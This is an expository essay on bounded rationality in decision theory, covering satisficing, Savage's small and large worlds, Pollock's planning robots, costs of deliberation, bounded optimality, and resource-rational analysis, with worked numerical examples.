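| Acceptance price on day one | Acceptance price on day two | Average sale price |
|---|---|---|
| $16,250 | $15,000 | $16,953 |
| $15,000 | $15,000 | $16,875 |
| $19,000 | $17,000 | $16,395 |
| $19,000 | $19,000 | $15,855 |
| Any offer | – | $15,000 |

The seller loses little if her level is roughly sensible, but a careless choice is expensive. Holding out for $15,000 on both days costs her only $78 on average. If she starts far too high, at $19,000, lowering her level to $17,000 on the second day recovers about half of what she would lose by staying at $19,000.

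The exact calculation takes a few minutes, but only because the example gives the chance of every offer on every day. Real sellers seldom know those chances. Simon's seller starts with a high price, watches the offers that come in and adjusts her price until she gets an offer she accepts, "without ever making probability calculations". He suggested that an agent's aspiration level rises when she finds satisfactory options easily and falls when she doesn't. She can also widen her search. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring a very large profit or ruin, and they had no way to compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to limit themselves to the options he gave them and tried to invent safer ones.

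This answers part of the objection, because an agent who adjusts her aspiration level doesn't have to get it right at the start. But she still has to decide how quickly to adjust it, and Simon gave no rule for that. Experience is also a poor guide for someone who sells one house in her life and gets three offers.

Simon agreed that an agent who could measure her payoffs and search costs on one scale would have an optimal amount of searching to do. The central argument of his paper was that she generally doesn't know those costs. According to the encyclopedia, many readers take him to have made satisficing itself the standard of rational choice. In his 1955 paper, he wrote more cautiously that we will usually need a broader criterion, one that treats both procedures as approximations, to find out whether one is more rational than the other. The comparison of sellers above uses expected value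 as such a criterion.

### Savage's restriction to small worlds

The house seller lacks some probabilities, but she knows that the next event will be an offer. Savage worried about decisions in which the agent doesn't even know what kind of event will come next. He restricted his theory to small worlds and called using it anywhere else "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous". Many economists have since applied it to decisions of every kind.

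The restriction makes sense given how Savage thought people arrive at consistent beliefs. His axioms describe a person whose judgements already fit together, and nobody starts out that way. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described the preparation he had in mind. The person makes snap judgements, checks them for consistency and revises them until none conflict. Savage did this himself when he revised his answers to Allais's gambles.

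Take the mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit. Her snap judgement is that the chance of a storm is 20 per cent. She also thinks that her barometer is as likely to fall this morning as not, that a storm is 60 per cent likely if it falls, and that a storm is 10 per cent likely if it doesn't. Those judgements imply that the overall chance of a storm is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35,

or 35 per cent, so she has to change something. If she is confident about what the barometer means, she can raise her 20 per cent to 35. If she is more confident about the 20 per cent, she might decide that the barometer falls on only one such morning in five.

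In Savage's ideal case, she does this for every piece of evidence that could reach her. She ends up with a single set of probabilities that settles in advance how she will respond to anything she learns. She has already done the hard thinking by then, so Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, only saves her from having to remember all her answers.

One barometer gives her two possible mornings to consider, but twenty yes-or-no observations would give her more than a million, so the amount of calculation is a problem here too. Even an agent with unlimited computing power can't work out in advance what she would believe after an event she has never thought of. Isaac Newton had no reason to consider how he would respond to evidence that a photon can be in two places at once. After such evidence, an agent may need a new list of possibilities as well as new probabilities,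 and Savage's axioms don't include a method for making that list. Economists call a decision problem of this kind a large world.

A defender of formal theory might suggest that the agent add "something I haven't thought of" to her list and give it a small probability. She would then no longer be certain that the list is complete. But without knowing what the unknown thing is, she can't say how good or bad it would be under each of her options, or what she would believe afterwards. She needs the first to calculate an expected utility and the second to prepare for the unknown thing as Savage required.

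This removes one reason to think that expected utility must work best in large worlds, namely that a person whose judgements all fit together would follow it. It doesn't prove that rules of thumb work better there. Gigerenzer and his colleagues claim that simple heuristics often do, but they need evidence of how well the heuristics perform to establish that.

### When a small model is good enough

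Every model of a real decision leaves something out, so Savage's restriction, read strictly, would rule out nearly every practical use of his theory. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, asked when the omissions are harmless.

They imagined two people who both maximize expected utility. One is aware of everything relevant, including every action open to her, and the other of only part of it. The second might be deciding whether to buy flood insurance for her house in Houston, and one possibility she considers is a hurricane at Galveston. Her model is adequate if the choice she makes using it would also be part of the best overall plan for someone aware of everything.

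Grant and Quiggin proved that two conditions together guarantee this. The first is that the events she considers are statistically independent of the ones she doesn't. The second concerns her utilities. If u₁ is the utility of the part of her life that the model covers and u₂ is the utility of the rest, her total utility must have the form

u = u₁ + u₂ + k·u₁·u₂,

where k is a constant. If k is zero, the two parts simply add up. She can then maximize the first part without thinking about the second, even if the events are related. If k is not zero, we can rewrite the formula as

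1 + k·u = (1 + k·u₁)(1 + k·u₂).

Grant and Quiggin require both factors on the right to be positive. When the two sets of events are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. So the choice that is best for the part she has considered remains best whatever happens in the part she hasn't.

When gains and losses are sums of money, constant absolute risk aversion is one way to meet the condition on utility. In Rabin and Weizsäcker's theorem, the same property lets a person decide one gamble at a time without choosing a dominated pair. An agent with such preferences can safely ignore independent risks to the rest of her wealth, including those she has never thought of.

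Grant and Quiggin's conditions, which they call "quite stringent", fail easily. Suppose a hurricane that flooded the house would also close the refinery where its owner works, and she hasn't thought of this. The two losses would come together, so if she is averse to risk, the insurance is worth more to her than she would calculate from her model. She also can't check the conditions herself, because she would have to compare her model with the full world, which requires knowing what she has left out.

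She may still suspect that her model is incomplete because similar models have failed before. In that case, Grant and Quiggin suggest that she might modify expected utility or supplement it with heuristics based on experience. Their example is the precautionary principle, under which people avoid actions that might do serious harm even when the evidence is incomplete. Grant and Quiggin also point out that a heuristic can take loose account of many considerations, whereas a formal model needs so much detail about each one that in practice it usually covers few.

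### Plans that can always be beaten

An agent who knows everything that could happen still has to decide what to count as an option. The philosopher John Pollock wanted to design robots that could act on their own in complicated surroundings, such as a rover exploring an unfamiliar planet. His *Against Optimality* argues that decision theory gives such a robot no usable set of options.

The classical theory compares single actions. Pollock's example against this is a one-ton truck that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. It can carry both on one trip, but this risks damaging its springs. Suppose delivering the gold is worth 10 and delivering the silver is worth 8, and we subtract 1 for each trip and an average of 5 for damage from overloading. A trip with the gold alone is then worth 9, one with the silver alone 7, and one with both 12. The overloaded trip is the best of the three,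 but making two trips would be worth 9 + 7 = 16. Pollock noted in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (2003) that the classical theory has an agent choose from a set of alternative actions but leaves open whether she could perform more than one of them.

Pollock thinks that comparing whole plans and choosing the one with the highest expected value also fails, and he explains why with an office robot. The robot has to copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices, and a second delivery would add no value. Suppose a delivery is worth 10, minus 2 for the trip to office 1 or 3 for the trip to office 2. Delivering only to office 1 is then worth 8, delivering only to office 2 is worth 7, and delivering to both is worth 10 − 5 = 5. Pollock counts two plans as competitors when carrying out both would be worse than carrying out at least one of them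 alone, so these two compete, and the plan for office 1 has the higher value.

But the robot could also deliver to office 2 and then recharge its battery. If recharging is worth 4, this plan is worth 11 and now beats the competing plan of delivering to office 1.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Office 1 | 8 |
| Office 2, then recharge | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| Office 1, then recharge | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| Office 2, then recharge, then fetch the post (worth 3) | 7 + 4 + 3 = 14 |

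Each plan in the table has a lower expected value than the one below it, and the robot can keep adding plans as long as it can think of useful errands. If it may adopt a plan only when no competing plan has a higher expected value, it can hardly ever adopt one. Pollock calls this result absurd and concludes that a good plan doesn't have to be optimal.

Pollock defends the comparison against the possible objection that it is unfair because recharging a battery has nothing to do with delivering a document. He answers that delivering gold has nothing to do with delivering silver either, yet the right choice for the truck was to combine the two deliveries.

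A better reply would be to add the same errands to both sides. Office 1 then stays ahead by 1 however many errands the robot adds, as long as each errand adds the same net value whichever office the robot visits. But if the charger is next to office 2 and delivering there saves the robot 2 on the trip to recharge, delivering to office 2 and recharging is worth 13, against 12 for office 1, so the better delivery depends on what else the robot will do that day.

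If the robot followed this reasoning to its end, it would compare plans for everything it will ever do. Pollock calls these universal plans. Nobody can add another errand to a universal plan, and any two of them compete, so it is at least plausible that one could be the best. Savage considered the idea that choosing rationally means choosing among universal plans, but rejected it because the world is too complicated.

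Pollock shows how complicated a universal plan would be by imagining a robot that can recognize only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings. The robot can distinguish 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰, and a universal plan has to include an action for each. For comparison, he cites an estimate of 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe. General instructions that cover many situations at once would shorten the plan, but he doesn't believe they could shorten it enough. He admits that huge numbers of situations don't always make a problem hard. People quickly solve his puzzle about removing 300 blocks, some of them greasy, from a table, although none of the planning programs he surveyed could handle it.

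### Improving the plan already in place

Pollock calls his alternative locally global planning. The robot keeps a master plan of all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. Even a long master plan is far smaller than a universal plan. Thirty plans of ten steps each add up to 300 instructions, whereas a universal plan covering just the circumstances those plans mention would need 2³⁰⁰.

The robot doesn't ask whether a new plan is the best one possible. It asks whether a change would improve the master plan. If M is the current master plan, C is a proposed change and EV stands for expected value, then the marginal expected value of the change is

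EV(M with C made) − EV(M).

The robot should make a change if it raises the value of its master plan. Suppose the plan is to deliver to office 1 and then recharge, which is worth 12, and the robot discovers the charger next to office 2. Delivering to office 2 instead raises the plan's value to 13, so the robot switches.

Some improvements require several changes at once. If the truck's current plan is the overloaded trip, worth 12, replacing it with a trip for the gold alone lowers the value to 9. An agent that considered only one replacement at a time would keep the overloaded trip and never find the two trips that are together worth 16. Pollock's rule lets a change delete several plans and add several others, but the agent still has to think of making two trips.

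Pollock distinguishes his proposal from satisficing. As he describes Simon's theory, a satisficer sets a threshold, accepts a plan that reaches it and remains content even if she later discovers a better one. Pollock's robot provisionally accepts any plan that is better than doing nothing and replaces it as soon as it finds an improvement. The contrast holds for a renter who has signed a lease and stopped looking, but it fits Simon's account as a whole less well, because in that account success raises the agent's aspirations for the next choice.

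The paper's title suggests a more radical break with formal theory than Pollock makes. His robot doesn't search for the best possible master plan, but it still needs probabilities and utilities, and it prefers whichever of two master plans has the higher expected value. Someone could accept his whole argument and still think that expected utility is the right measure of how good a plan is.

The procedure is local because the robot assumes that the values of separate plans can be added together unless it has a reason to think the plans interfere with each other. It can then judge most errands on their own, which is faster than working out the expected value of a long master plan every time an errand comes up. This works only if the robot detects the exceptions, such as a plan to run an instrument that needs a lot of power when an earlier plan will already have drained the battery. Pollock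 thought that programmers could write algorithms to look for interference, but he said it "remains to be seen" whether the search could be efficient. He had not built the planner, so his paper describes what a good one should do without evidence of how well it would perform.

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) gave an earlier account of how plans reduce the work of deciding. For Bratman, someone who forms an intention settles a question and normally stops thinking about it. If she intends to catch the nine o'clock train, she doesn't consider a nine o'clock breakfast meeting, because it conflicts with her plan. She still has to work out how to get to the station, so the intention directs her thinking as well as limiting it. She will sometimes miss a better option, but Bratman thought this could be reasonable if her habits about when to reconsider serve her well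 over time. A robot like Pollock's needs such habits too, since it can't examine every possible change to its master plan.

### What a faster computer would change

More computing power would help a chess player a lot. The rules fix every possibility in advance, so the only obstacle to finding the best move is the amount of calculation required, and a defender of formal theory can recommend calculating further whenever the game is important enough. Part of Simon's case therefore disappears as computing power grows. His house seller would benefit less, because she lacks information about future buyers that calculation can't supply.

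In a large world, there are possibilities the agent doesn't know exist, so she can't judge whether thinking about them is worth the effort. Higher stakes give her a reason to look harder for possibilities she may have missed, but they don't give her a way to know when she has found them all.

A faster processor would let Pollock's robot compare longer plans, but the robot still couldn't find a best one, because it could always extend any plan with another errand. To reach an optimum, it would have to plan its entire existence, which would require a complete list of the situations it might ever meet. A rover on an unexplored planet can't compile that list, however fast its processor.

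## Counting the cost of deliberation within decision theory

A rover's designer can test several simple rules in advance under the conditions she expects, measure the time and battery power each one uses, and install the rule with the best net result. The rover then decides by a heuristic that its designer chose using expected utility. If heuristics and formal decision theory are related in this way, they don't compete. The computer scientist Jon Doyle held a similar view about thinking in general. He called economic rationality the proper framework for working out how to think when thinking takes effort, although he accepted that nobody could apply it directly.

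### What a thought is worth

The statistician I. J. Good called ordinary expected utility maximization type I rationality. He distinguished it from type II rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, 1995).

Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is equally likely to be worth 14 or 4. B is worth 9 on average, so an agent who doesn't think any further should take A. If thinking would reveal what B is worth, she could take B when it is worth 14 and A when it isn't. Her expected payoff would then be

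0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12.

Thinking raises her expected payoff from 10 to 12, so she should think only if it costs less than 2.

The gain comes entirely from the chance that she will change her mind. If B were worth either 9 or 5, she would take A whatever she discovered, so thinking would gain her nothing. If B were worth either 24 or −6, its average would still be 9, but thinking would raise her expected payoff by 7, to 17.

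Real thinking is also fallible. Suppose she reaches the right conclusion about B only 80 per cent of the time. When she concludes that B is good, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 4 = 12, so she takes it. Otherwise she takes A. Her overall expected payoff is 11, so thinking is worth only 1. If she is right 60 per cent of the time or less, thinking is worth nothing, because B's expected payoff would be no more than 10 even after a favourable conclusion.

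Once we count the effort of deliberation, the best method of choosing may break the axioms of decision theory. Tversky concluded in 1969 that a method that violates transitivity may be better when we account for the difficulty of evaluating the options. A car buyer who ignores small price differences could then be using a rational method to make irrational choices. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, calls this the problem of rational irrationality. It is hardly a problem for Good, who kept expected utility as the standard but applied it to the choice together with the thinking that led to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon also kept expected utility as the standard in his early work.

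Counting the cost of deliberation also changes the value of information. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) gives the example of a secret number between 1 and 1,000 that is worth $1,000,000 to anyone who learns it. The number is in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. The agent learns nothing about the secret number from the first 20 digits, so by the usual calculation they are worth nothing to her. But if she can try one combination a second, knowing those digits reduces the time she needs to try every possible combination from about 35,000 years to 12 days.

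Calculations like these are one form of metareasoning. A chess program can use them to choose which positions to examine, since examining another position is worthwhile only if it might lead to a better move and there is time. In 1989, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published a method that does some of this work beforehand, so that a program can quickly estimate how a computation would affect its next action. Russell and Subramanian regard such methods as useful approximations but see no reason to think that any of them makes the best possible use of the program's time.

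### Deciding how to decide

The agent choosing between A and B had to do some thinking to work out that thinking was worth 2. Suppose she also doesn't know what thinking will cost, and believes that 1 and 5 are equally likely. The average is 3, which is more than 2, so she should take A without thinking. But if she first found out the cost, she could think when it was 1, for a net payoff of 11, and take A when it was 5. That would raise her expected payoff from 10 to 10.5. Finding out the cost is therefore worth 0.5, but working out this figure also takes effort, and so does deciding whether to work it out.

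An agent who must justify each calculation with another one will never start. This is the usual objection to type II rationality. The regress would matter less if each new calculation were easier than the last, but Russell and Subramanian point out that deciding how to think is often harder than the original problem.

The agent choosing between A and B could be unsure what thinking would reveal, but Savage's axioms rule out such uncertainty in his example of a bet on a remote digit of π. The axioms require the bettor to be certain of everything that follows logically from what she knows, and the digit follows from it. If she is already certain of the digit, she gains nothing by computing it. So before a theorist can account for the effort of thinking, the theory has to be weakened enough for thinking to have a benefit.

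One way to do this is to let the bettor treat logically impossible situations as possible. She can imagine ten worlds, one for each value of the digit, and give each a probability of 10 per cent, although nine of them contradict arithmetic. If a correct guess pays $10, guessing is worth $1 on average and computing the digit is worth $9 more, so she should compute it only if that costs less than $9. Good suggested instead that she imagine an accomplice who knows the digit and won't tell her. She can then be uncertain about what the accomplice knows without being uncertain about arithmetic.

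Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, uses impossible worlds to tackle the regress itself. In one of his examples, an agent can take $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. She could try to work that out on a calculator, so an economist modelling her choice has to include this among her options, along with the two prizes. She may not know whether the calculator can do it, so the economist also has to add ways of finding that out, such as buying a book of algorithms, and she may be unsure about the book too.

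Lipman asked whether the economist can ever finish this list. Let U(O) be the agent's uncertainty about a set of options O, and let D(U) be all the options she has when her uncertainty is U, including every way of reducing it. The list is complete if

O = D(U(O)).

At that point, every way of resolving her uncertainty about the options is already one of the options. Lipman proved that such a set always exists, provided there is a limit to how much a single computation can reveal. The economist may have to continue the list past every finite level to reach it, because the agent could do one computation from the first level, one from the second and so on, and that procedure belongs to none of those levels.

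The agent doesn't have to go through all these levels herself. She picks whichever of the options she perceives looks best to her, and Lipman argues that only whim could explain her doing otherwise. He concludes that economists can consistently assume that someone with limited reasoning uses the "optimal" decision procedure.

This partly answers Savage, who suspected that a theory allowing for the effort of thinking would lead to paradox. But "optimal" here means only that the procedure looks best to the agent. If she mistakenly believes that a one-second calculation will take a year, refusing to do it is optimal in Lipman's sense. His proof also doesn't show how to construct the complete set of options, and it takes the agent's perceptions as given. He acknowledges that these may depend on details that would be irrelevant to a perfect reasoner. Someone with a table of 45,000 strategies will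 probably notice that the first is worse than another if the better one is in row 2, but may miss it if the better one is in row 20,000. Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser had analysed the regress in 1988, and Lipman notes that their approach and conclusions were quite different from his.

Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, treats the regress as a problem for the agent. People do stop deciding how to decide after a few steps, and Lin asks what makes it rational to stop. Lipman's theorem doesn't explain this, because it is about the economist's model. The example of A and B suggests part of an answer. B can't be worth more than 14, so the agent can see at once that thinking further won't gain her more than 4. If she is sure that any further thought would lose her more than that, she can take A without calculating anything else. When thinking would lose her less,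 this rough limit doesn't settle whether to stop, and she will need a habit or rule for that.

### Choosing the program

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by applying the standard of rationality to the agent's program. Type II rationality requires the agent to deliberate in the best way before each decision, whereas bounded optimality only requires her to run the program that does best on average among those her machine can run. A designer can choose that program, or learning may produce it, so the agent doesn't need to work out why the program is best.

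For a machine M, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax over l in L(M) of Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E).

L(M) is the set of programs that M can run, p(E) is the probability that the agent will be in environment E, and V(l, M, E) is the value of everything that happens when M runs program l in E. The sum covers all environments, and "argmax" picks the program with the largest total.

Bounded optimality has no separate penalty for deliberation time because a slow program already gets worse results. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would find the best move, but Russell and Subramanian say it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose on time. A bounded-optimal chess program, however, must exist for any given computer. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory, for example, can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the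 best average results against a given group of opponents under tournament rules, though nobody knows which.

The choice between A and B shows how moving the decision to a designer helps. Suppose the agent will face that choice 1,000 times, and checking what thinking would cost takes 0.2 each time. The designer can compare three programs:

| Program | Average net payoff per choice |
|---|---|
| Never think | 10 |
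| Always think | 12 − 3 = 9 |
| Check the cost, and think only if it is 1 | 10.5 − 0.2 = 10.3 |

The designer installs the program that checks the cost. Suppose comparing the programs costs her 100. That would be far too much for a single choice, but over 1,000 choices the better program gains 300. She still faces a regress, because she has to decide how long to look for a good program. But she faces it only once, and the agent doesn't face it before every choice.

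### A machine for sorting letters

Russell and Subramanian illustrated bounded optimality with a machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters into bins. It must sort each letter before the next arrives, or it will jam. Suppose the designer can install a quick procedure, which takes 1 second and gives a result worth 4 on average, and a slow one, which takes 6 seconds and gives a result worth 10. The machine can also run the quick procedure and then the slow one, using the best result it has when the next letter arrives.

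| Program | Next letter arrives after exactly 6 seconds | Next letter equally likely to arrive at any time within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 4 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 |
| Slow only | 10 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Quick, then slow | 4 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.4 |

When the designer knows the deadline, she should install the best procedure that will finish in time. Russell and Subramanian proved that a single procedure is also best when there is no deadline but each second of running time reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount. She then chooses the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that loss. When the deadline is uncertain, she may do better with a series of procedures that starts with a crude one and moves on to more careful ones.

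They also simulated a mail sorter with a choice of 40 neural networks, which took from 1 to 40 seconds to read a postcode. When letters arrived at the best rate for the machine, about six a minute, the best series of networks earned about 7 per cent more than the best single network, without any extra computing power. This advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable.

A bounded-optimal agent may therefore be a collection of rules of thumb. Russell and Subramanian agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating, and someone who saw only its rules might well call it ad hoc. But they proved that their collection of rules is the best for a given machine and a given pattern of arrivals.

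The proof requires those arrival times, and the general definition requires a probability for every environment the agent might be in. A post office can measure how often letters arrive, but the designer of a planetary rover has no comparable data for an unexplored planet. She therefore faces Savage's problem of large worlds, as the rover does. She can choose the best program for the planets she has thought of, but it may still fail if the rover lands on one she didn't consider.

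### Good enough with a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is also fragile. A small change to the computer's speed or memory could make a different program the best one, so few general results are possible. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has this property if there is a fixed number k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments and for every rival program l′,

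V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n).

V* is a program's value in the worst environment of complexity n, and kM is the same machine made k times faster. In other words, the program does at least as well as any rival when its machine is k times as fast as the rival's. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors in running time when they compare algorithms.

With this definition, a designer can build a good program without knowing the deadline. The program runs the best procedure for a time limit of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the best result so far. If the deadline is 5 seconds, the 8-second procedure must be at least as good as anything that finishes in time, and the program completes it after 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds. On a machine four times as fast, this takes 3.75 seconds. Four times the speed is always enough, because the first time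 limit that covers the deadline is less than twice the deadline, and running all the procedures up to and including that one takes less than twice its time limit.

The worst-case definition doesn't need a probability for each environment, but someone still has to choose which environments to include. It is useful to an engineer who can buy a faster computer, but less useful when applied to an animal, which may be eaten because its brain is four times too slow. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such a program only if k were not enormous.

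### Applying the idea to people

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to human psychology. They ask which heuristic would be best for a brain with limited speed, memory and basic operations. In simplified form, the answer is

h* = argmax over h in H of (expected utility of the result of h − expected cost of running h),

where H is the set of heuristics that the brain can run. This extends the comparison between an exact method and a rule of thumb to every procedure available to the person.

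In 1961, the economist George Stigler weighed the benefit of finding a lower price against the time it takes to visit more shops. Lieder and Griffiths also count the effort of thinking about the prices once the shopper knows them. By their measure, working out how useful each product would be in every possible situation may be worse than comparing the prices.

They think evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved this optimization problem for most decisions, often by producing a simple rule. They don't claim that people solve it before using a heuristic. They accept that these processes have limits too. A person may need heuristics for choosing heuristics, and the ones she learns can only suit the information she and her ancestors had about the environment. So they don't expect anyone's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational, and say it is too early to know how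 close people come.

In resource-rational analysis, a researcher first describes the problem a person has to solve and its ideal solution. She then makes assumptions about which mental operations are available and how much time and other resources they use, derives the best procedure that uses those operations, and compares its predictions with what people do. If the predictions are wrong, she revises her assumptions and repeats the analysis, unless the assumptions are already realistic enough.

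In 2014, Edward Vul and colleagues used this kind of analysis to find how many mental simulations a person should run before deciding. Suppose she has two options and earns 10 for choosing the better one and nothing for the other. Each simulation has a 70 per cent chance of showing the better option ahead, and she chooses the option that comes out ahead more often. She runs an odd number of simulations to avoid ties. The table shows her average payoff after subtracting the cost of the simulations.

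| Simulations | Chance of choosing the better option | Each costs 0.5 | Each costs 0.2 | Each costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | **6.50** | 6.80 | 6.90 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 6.34 | 7.24 | 7.54 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 5.87 | **7.37** | 7.87 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 5.24 | 7.34 | 8.04 |
| 9 | 90.1% | 4.51 | 7.21 | 8.11 |
| 11 | 92.2% | 3.72 | 7.02 | **8.12** |
| 13 | 93.8% | 2.88 | 6.78 | 8.08 |

If each simulation takes 0.5 off her payoff, she should run only one and trust it, even though it will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. An observer who ignored that deduction would think her careless. Her payoff also changes little near the best number of simulations, so she loses little by running seven when five would be best.

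### Charging for evidence and limiting memory

Halpern and colleagues describe two ways of including an agent's limits in decision theory. One is to let her choose an algorithm and charge her for the computing it does. Suppose she wins $1,000 if she says correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 if she is wrong, and gets $1 if she passes. She might choose an algorithm that runs a quick test and passes if the test doesn't give an answer soon enough.

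They use the same approach to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions. If reading each piece of evidence takes even a little time or effort, an agent eventually reaches a point where one more piece is unlikely to change her mind, and she should stop reading. Any later evidence has no effect on her, however strong it is.

Stopping once the evidence favours one side by a set margin can lead two people to opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose two jurors stop listening once one side is two points ahead. One starts a point towards guilt and the other a point towards innocence. The first piece of evidence suggests guilt and the next three suggest innocence, each by one point. The first juror stops after one piece and decides on guilt, while the second stops after three and decides on innocence.

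| | Start | After piece 1 | After piece 2 | After piece 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First juror | Guilt by 1 | Guilt by 2, stops | – | – | Guilty |
| Second juror | Innocence by 1 | Level | Innocence by 1 | Innocence by 2, stops | Innocent |

If both jurors had listened to all the evidence, they would have leaned towards innocence. Halpern and colleagues argue that such disagreements can result from "quite rational" decisions about how much evidence to process. They show that stopping early can be optimal for someone who loses some utility with each piece of evidence they process. They don't show that real jurors stop for this reason, and the loss would have to be large enough to justify the verdicts that jurors get wrong.

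The other approach limits how much the agent can remember, rather than penalizing her for thinking. It treats her as a finite automaton, a machine that is in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them in response to signals. In 2002, Andrea Wilson worked out the best automaton for an agent who has to judge whether the world is good or bad after a long series of signals. It uses only the strongest signal for each side, whereas an agent with unlimited memory would use every type of signal. Its states form a line, and once it reaches either end it is very unlikely to move back. The order of the signals therefore affects its judgment, which wouldn't happen with unlimited memory.

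Halpern and colleagues studied a world that can change between good and bad. A risky action yields 1 when the world is good and −1 when it is bad, while a safe action yields 0. The agent gets signals about the world only while she takes the risky action. Their automaton is a counter. At zero, it takes the safe action but occasionally tries the risky one. Above zero, it takes the risky action, moving up a step after a strong good signal and down a step after a strong bad one.

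An agent who always knew the state of the world would earn 0.5 per round on average, because the world is good half the time. One who acted at random would earn nothing. In simulations where the world had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing each round, a counter with five states earned more than 0.4, and even one with two states earned more than 0.15. Halpern and colleagues also proved that as the counter gains states, its payoff can get as close as we like to 0.5 if the world changes rarely enough.

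The counter doesn't calculate probabilities or expected utilities, but the theorists used expected payoff to set its exploration rate and measure its success. They couldn't identify the best automaton for a given number of states, so another automaton with the same number of states might do better.

### Choosing the costs afterwards

All of these models are open to an objection, which the table of mental simulations illustrates. If someone runs five simulations, we can say that each one costs her about 0.2 and call her behaviour optimal. If she runs eleven, we can say that each one costs 0.1. A researcher who can choose the costs after seeing the behaviour can make almost anything look like the best use of limited resources.

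Lieder and Griffiths concede that their method lets researchers adjust two assumptions that traditional rational models don't, about which mental resources people have and what it costs to use them. They also report Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford's complaint that there is no principled way to make these assumptions and that existing analyses make very different ones. Other commentators worried that researchers would tell "just-so" stories, which explain each result after the fact.

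Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers must base the assumed limits on evidence or test them. In the example, running five simulations is optimal only if each costs between about 0.19 and 0.26. We can test this explanation by keeping that range fixed and doubling the payoff for choosing correctly. She should then run nine or eleven simulations, and if she still runs five, the explanation fails. The explanation also predicts that she should take about five times as long to decide with five simulations as with one. Researchers need the same kind of test for Conlisk's proposal that departures from perfect rationality should vary with the time and effort of deliberation.

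Some resource-rational predictions have failed. Rafal Bogacz and colleagues calculated when people should stop gathering evidence if they want to earn the most per second in simple perceptual tasks, such as judging which way most of the dots on a screen are moving. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather too much evidence by this standard. A researcher could add another factor to the model, perhaps the unpleasantness of being wrong, but she would then need separate evidence for it.

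Part of their reply is less convincing. When someone performs badly, it can be hard to tell whether she has a poor strategy or tight limits. Lieder and Griffiths say that assuming she does as well as her limits allow solves this problem, because the researcher can then work out the limits from her behaviour. It does, but the same behaviour can't then also be evidence for the assumption. They can accept this, since they treat optimality as a way of generating hypotheses to test. But someone who wants to conclude that people's heuristics are the best available needs to measure the limits in one task and predict behaviour in another.

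Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty. The designer of a mail sorter can time each network before choosing which to install, so she knows the costs in advance. Halpern and colleagues expect that researchers can test assumptions about people's computing costs by experiment, but their own explanation of first impressions requires only that reading a signal have some cost greater than zero. It predicts that people will eventually stop paying attention, but predicting when would require measuring that cost.

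## How hard exact calculation is, and whether good rules are easier to find

The argument from difficulty assumes that calculating the best option exactly is hard, and often very hard. Its supporters often count the possibilities an agent would have to consider, as Pollock did when he argued that no robot could plan its whole existence. But he also described a puzzle that people solve almost at once, even though it has far more possible situations than his simple robot could distinguish.

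A table holds 300 numbered blocks, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs $2 and sends a robot arm to remove that block, and the player earns $100 if the arm succeeds. The arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only one time in ten, and each block has a 50 per cent chance of being greasy. The player has 300 chances to press a button. Between chances she can pay $1 to see which blocks are left, but not which are greasy.

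Each block can be on or off the table and greasy or clean, so there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible situations, or about 10¹⁸⁰. The player can't see the grease, so a program that treats the puzzle as a general planning problem must also track what she knows. Pollock put the number of states of knowledge she could reach at more than 301³⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁷⁴⁴. Most of the planning programs he surveyed could not represent the puzzle. Yet everyone he tried it on quickly found the best plan, which is to press each button once and never look.

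The arithmetic is short. The first press of a button removes the block with a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it is worth

0.55 × $100 − $2 = $53.

If the block is still there afterwards, it must be greasy, so a second press is worth only

0.1 × $100 − $2 = $8.

No press is ever worth more than $53, so 300 presses can't be worth more than $15,900 on average. Pressing each button once is worth exactly that, so no plan can beat it.

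Pollock's explanation is that a player needs to consider only the situations her own plan might lead to. It also helps that the blocks are alike, that removing one doesn't affect the others, and that every press uses one chance. Suppose instead that some blocks use more chances than others. The player has ten chances left and three blocks to choose from. One block uses six chances and is worth $66, and the other two each use five and are worth $50. The first block earns the most per chance, but taking it leaves her with four chances, too few for another block. She should take the other two, for $100. This is easy with three blocks, but with hundreds of unequal blocks she faces the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

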